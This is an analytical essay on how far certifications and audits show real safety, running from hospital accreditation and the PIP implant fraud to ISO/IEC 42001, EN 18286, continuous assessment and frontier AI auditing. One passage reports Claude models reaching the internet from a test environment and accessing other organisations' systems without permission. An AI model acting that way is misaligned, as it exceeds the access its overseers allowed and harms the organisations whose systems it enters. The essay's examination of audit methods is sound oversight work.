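Hospitals give researchers an outcome that is much harder to dispute. To receive payments from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, a hospital can either obtain private accreditation, usually from the Joint Commission, or pass a state inspection. In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using records of more than four million patients aged 65 or over.

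| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | Inspected by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 common medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, six common types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. The difference in readmissions did, though it was less than one percentage point. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other private bodies.

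In these figures, private accreditation was associated with little or no advantage over a government inspection. Both groups were inspected, so the comparison doesn't show that inspecting hospitals is useless. The hospitals also chose which route to take, so the small differences may have existed before accreditation. The researchers could adjust only for differences between patients that appeared in the records. If accredited hospitals treated people who were sicker in ways the records didn't show, the true advantage could be larger.

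### The PIP breast implants

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold breast implants across Europe with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, assessed the company's quality system and the implants' design documents. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants, which were more likely to rupture than other brands.

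TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that time it did not inspect the company's business records or have any implants tested. PIP's founder later admitted that he had told employees to hide the truth from the auditors. This was an extreme form of decoupling, because the factory made a different product from the one described in the documents.

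The auditors could have compared the amount of approved gel PIP had bought with the number of implants it had sold, or cut open a few finished implants and analysed the contents. Instead, they mostly examined documents in which the company described how it operated. Reading those documents more carefully probably wouldn't have exposed the fraud.

One of the women sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that it had been negligent.

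The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of products, or check the manufacturing process in some other way. A manufacturer that sets out to deceive its auditors can pass repeated audits of its quality system if nobody examines its products. Most manufacturers don't set out to do this, and a single case of fraud can't show how often certification fails.

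### Which outcomes certification tracks

The table sets the size of each difference beside the evidence that certification caused it.

| Outcome | Difference at certified organisations | Evidence that certification caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of clean-air rules | About 1.8 fewer months in two years | Moderate, though imprecise |
| Injuries and illnesses, United States | 20% fewer after certification | Moderate |
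| Severe accidents, Denmark | About 14% fewer | Weak, since the gap came first |
| Toxic releases | From no clear difference to larger cuts, depending on the study | Disputed |
| Business survival and growth | Better | Moderate, but not through proven gains in quality |
| Hospital deaths, medical conditions | At most 0.4 percentage points fewer | Weak |

Certification seems to work best when the required procedures act directly on the outcome. Potoski and Prakash suggest that companies break environmental rules either deliberately or because they don't know what the rules require. ISO 14001 requires companies to look for the causes of their breaches, which helps those that don't know the rules, and outside audits may discourage deliberate violations. Most hospital accreditation requirements affect deaths much less directly, because whether a patient dies also depends on the illness and the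 staff's skill.

Certification can also help more where performance starts out poor, as with the heaviest polluters among transport equipment makers. But the companies that gain most from certification aren't necessarily the best choice for a buyer who wants a safe supplier, because others may have been safe all along.

When an outcome is easy to count, buyers can ask for the figures. They would learn more about a factory's safety from its injury rate over the past five years, with an explanation of how it recorded injuries, than from a certificate associated with an average difference of 14%.

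## What an AI management-system certificate says about the AI system

An ambulance service that finds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on a software company's website may conclude that the company's software is safe. The certificate supports that conclusion only if four other statements are true:

1. The certificate's scope includes the company's work on this software.
2. The company follows the procedures that the auditor examined.
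3. Those procedures lead to safe software.
4. Nothing important has changed since the audit.

Suppose the ambulance service is 90% sure of each statement, given that the ones before it are true. It can then be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one of them is false, the software may still be safe, but the certificate is only weak evidence that it is.

### Whether the scope includes the system

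A company that applies for certification decides which of its activities the management system covers, so one with ten products can certify its management of a single product. The scope statement on the certificate describes what is covered. A separate document, the statement of applicability, lists which of the standard's suggested controls the company uses and why it left out the others. A buyer can't determine the scope or the controls from a certification logo alone.

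At least one leading AI developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds a certificate. Anthropic announced that the accredited certification body Schellman had certified it, and hoped this would give the public further assurance of its commitment to safety. The certificate is also listed in a public register, in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). In an archive of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes such certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That description is fair as long as readers notice that it refers to the company's way of managing risk and not to the model itself.

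Other companies have used looser wording. ServiceNow, which sells software for running office and IT work, writes about customers "using certified AI services", although services can't be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. In a footnote to the same announcement, ServiceNow limits the scope of its certificate. Anaplan, which makes business-planning software, writes that an independently audited system "actually proves" a vendor's commitments to transparency and accountability. On the same page, it describes the audit more accurately, as an evaluation of the processes a company uses to develop, deploy and monitor AI.

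The scope matters even more when a product contains another company's AI. If the ambulance software uses a language model from a certified developer, the developer's certificate does not cover the ambulance software company's own work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together, and found that such audits look for faults between components, between a system and its surroundings, and between separate systems. In the ambulance software, an auditor who tested only the language model would miss it if the speech recogniser turned "can't breathe" into "can breathe", the dispatcher's screen hid a flag, or the ranking conflicted with another program that assigns vehicles.

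Auditors also have fewer tools for examining a whole system than for examining the model. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. About two-thirds of the documents in their own review propose an audit approach instead of applying an existing one.

### Whether the company follows its procedures

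The certificate is most useful as evidence for the second statement, because that is what auditors check. But they visit only at intervals. Suppose a company that updates its software every week stops reviewing the updates a month after an audit. By the next annual visit, it will have published about 48 unreviewed updates. The auditor should notice the gap in the records, but customers will have been using unreviewed software for 11 months.

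### Whether the procedures work

A company can follow every procedure and still sell a poor product, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum level of performance. The older management-system standards had mixed results.

One company's record is not enough to judge whether certified procedures work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. These cases could be evidence that certified procedures failed, or that good procedures led the company to find and report them. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing whether the certificate's scope included the test environments, and how often such incidents happen at similar companies without a certificate.

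Comparing incident rates across many certified and uncertified companies would be better than arguing about one company, but the study would have to be large. If 10% of uncertified companies and 5% of certified ones had a serious incident in a year, researchers would need about 435 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for differences in reporting, since a certified company may record more incidents simply because it looks for them.

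Testing the products would avoid the reporting problem. Researchers could recruit companies that sell hiring tools, including some about to seek certification, and run every tool on the same hidden set of applications. A year after the first certificates, they would test the tools again on new applications and compare the changes between the companies that had planned to seek certification and the rest. If the changes had a standard deviation of ten points across companies, about 63 companies in each group would give the same 80% probability of detecting a five-point benefit.

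The researchers could avoid a selection effect by offering to pay for certification at a random half of the companies that want it and asking the others to wait. They should also record each certificate's scope, because a certificate that covers only a company's internal chatbot shouldn't be expected to improve its hiring tool.

### Changes after the audit

If the ambulance software company replaces its model, an earlier finding that the software flags 92% of life-threatening calls applies only to the old version, but a finding that the company tests every model before release may still be true. The certificate can therefore remain useful after an update, but only if the company's procedure for handling updates works.

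Sometimes the change comes from a supplier. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. If a supplier replaced a model without warning, the problem could be less obvious, because the product would keep running but might make different mistakes.

Yearly surveillance audits are too infrequent to catch such changes quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one is no longer true. For the ambulance software, an auditor could write that the 92% figure applies only to the model version tested and only while at least 85% of callers speak English as a first language.

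### Why Europe wrote another standard

ISO/IEC 42001 was already available when CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286, their quality-management standard for the AI Act. They needed a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, while EN 18286 helps a provider comply with a law that protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

ISO's general guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a management system are normally the organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.

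Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 of every 100,000 applicants because of a disability. The applicants never find out why, so they don't complain, and the employers who bought the tool are satisfied. The fault hardly affects the provider's sales, and fixing it might cost more than it seems to be worth. Under the AI Act, the provider has to consider the harm to those applicants even if it loses no customers.

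ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risks. A conscientious company could use this process to find and fix a fault in its system. But the organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and an auditor can confirm that it applied them without deciding whether they are fair to the people affected.

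An organisation can leave a product out of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its duties under the EU AI Act cover every high-risk system it provides. The Act also requires its quality management to include monitoring these systems after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

EN 18286 therefore improves on ISO/IEC 42001 mainly on the first statement, about scope, and by focusing the procedures on harm to people. It does much less to show whether the procedures work, because the October 2025 draft let providers set their own quality objectives.

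### Continuous assessment

One proposal deals with changes by replacing occasional audits with automated checks that keep running. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is a technical specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published in January. It has four main steps, which for the ambulance software might look like this:

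1. **Scoping.** The company identifies the laws, standards and other requirements that apply, such as the AI Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy.
2. **Operationalisation.** It identifies the relevant qualities and risks, turns them into measurable requirements, chooses metrics and sets up the measurements. "Appropriate accuracy" might become a requirement to flag at least 90% of life-threatening calls.
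3. **Continuous assessment.** Software gathers evidence during development and use, stores the results and updates the system's conformity status.
4. **Documentation.** The company keeps the requirements, the measurement plan, the results and the evidence, so that others can trace how one led to another.

The specification provides for self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification. It separates the roles of the company being assessed, its auditor and the body that attests to its conformity.

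Software can check every hour whether a result meets a 90% threshold, but in the second step a person still has to decide that 90% is enough. On the self-assessment path, that person works for the provider.

Frequent checks can also raise false alarms. The ambulance service receives about 38 life-threatening calls a week. Software with a true recognition rate of 93% would flag fewer than 90% of them in about 27% of weeks, so a weekly check against that 90% threshold would wrongly fail it about 14 times a year. Pooling ten weeks of calls would reduce the chance of a false alarm to less than 2%. But if the software's true recognition rate suddenly dropped to 85%, the pooled rate would typically take about four weeks to fall below 90%.

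Two of ETSI's worked examples are an assistant for customer-support tickets that might leak personal data and a forecasting model whose input data might drift away from the data it learned from. Software can check for many of these leaks and shifts as they happen. But the ambulance service can't confirm that a call was life-threatening until doctors have reviewed the case, which may take weeks. It could monitor a quick substitute, such as a sudden rise in the share of calls that the software flags, and have doctors review a random sample each month.

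The American accountants' institute AICPA and the certifier AIUC already sell a joint assessment that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which AIUC repeats every quarter. Quarterly tests would miss a fault that appeared and disappeared between them, but they are more frequent than a yearly visit.

### Auditing the companies that build frontier models

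Brundage and colleagues address a different weakness, which is how little outsiders can see. Their proposal covers companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes decisions about safety, and AI that it uses only internally. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction.

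The proposal also has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best current practice, while still relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess company-wide risks more fully | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
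| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted than at AAL-2 | Research and early pilots, because it isn't yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Research first and pilots later, because it isn't yet feasible |

These levels would tell readers how thoroughly the auditor checked, which an ordinary certificate leaves out. Two auditors might both find no serious problems, one after reading the company's documents and the other after inspecting unreleased models and interviewing staff. The second finding deserves more trust, and the level would show this. The top level, if anyone could achieve it, would also deal with fraud like that at PIP.

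But an AAL-2 auditor could establish with little doubt that a company follows its own safety policy even if that policy is weak. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by having auditors also check companies against regulations and best industry practice. They also want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's.

That would make audits more independent, but auditors who choose their own criteria may also disagree more. Brundage and colleagues call standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent". They list high-quality standards among the most urgent needs, so that audits don't become a box-ticking exercise. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", similar to the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would have the power to hold auditors accountable, and the government would approve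 its standards.

Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and UL Solutions, and could gain business if companies adopted the proposal. The proposal might also make many auditors uncomfortable, because it seeks other ways of paying for audits and would limit companies' freedom to shop for a favourable auditor.

### The American commitment to outside auditors

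On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. (Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI.) The companies will soon have to decide what a frontier audit is in practice. Mascellino describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved.

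In December the companies agreed on two deadlines, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls.

Reuters gives no criteria for the auditors to apply. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls the accord's requirements for outside assessment broad and notes that the White House announced no way to enforce them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may develop shared criteria.

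The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. If the auditor then uses those standards as its criteria, the company will be judged against rules it wrote itself, much as Meta supplied definitions for its audits under the Digital Services Act. A more independent auditor could use that month to object to weak standards before the company adopts them.

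One of the promised controls, which should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", shows how much the auditors may have to decide. It states an outcome without specifying even who should have expected the access. An auditor could turn it into a criterion by running a model 10,000 times in a closed test environment and requiring that it never reach an outside system.

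Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.03%. If the company ran the model a million times a day under similar conditions, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 incidents a day. The auditor would need a much larger test or evidence about a second safeguard, such as a network block that works whatever the model does.

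The choice of auditor is just as open. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which certified Anthropic, so stricter qualifications could bring her company business, but her argument is still sound. Two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. One might pay for a week of interviews about its procedures, while the other might give a team of specialists months of access to its models.

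She also objects to firms assessing controls they helped design, and wants reports to state what the assessor left out. Both rules would help with the first of the four statements above, because readers could see which systems the audit covered and whether the auditor had a reason to avoid any.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies aim to have their independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. Unless the auditors work very quickly, the committees will have no audit findings to read by then.
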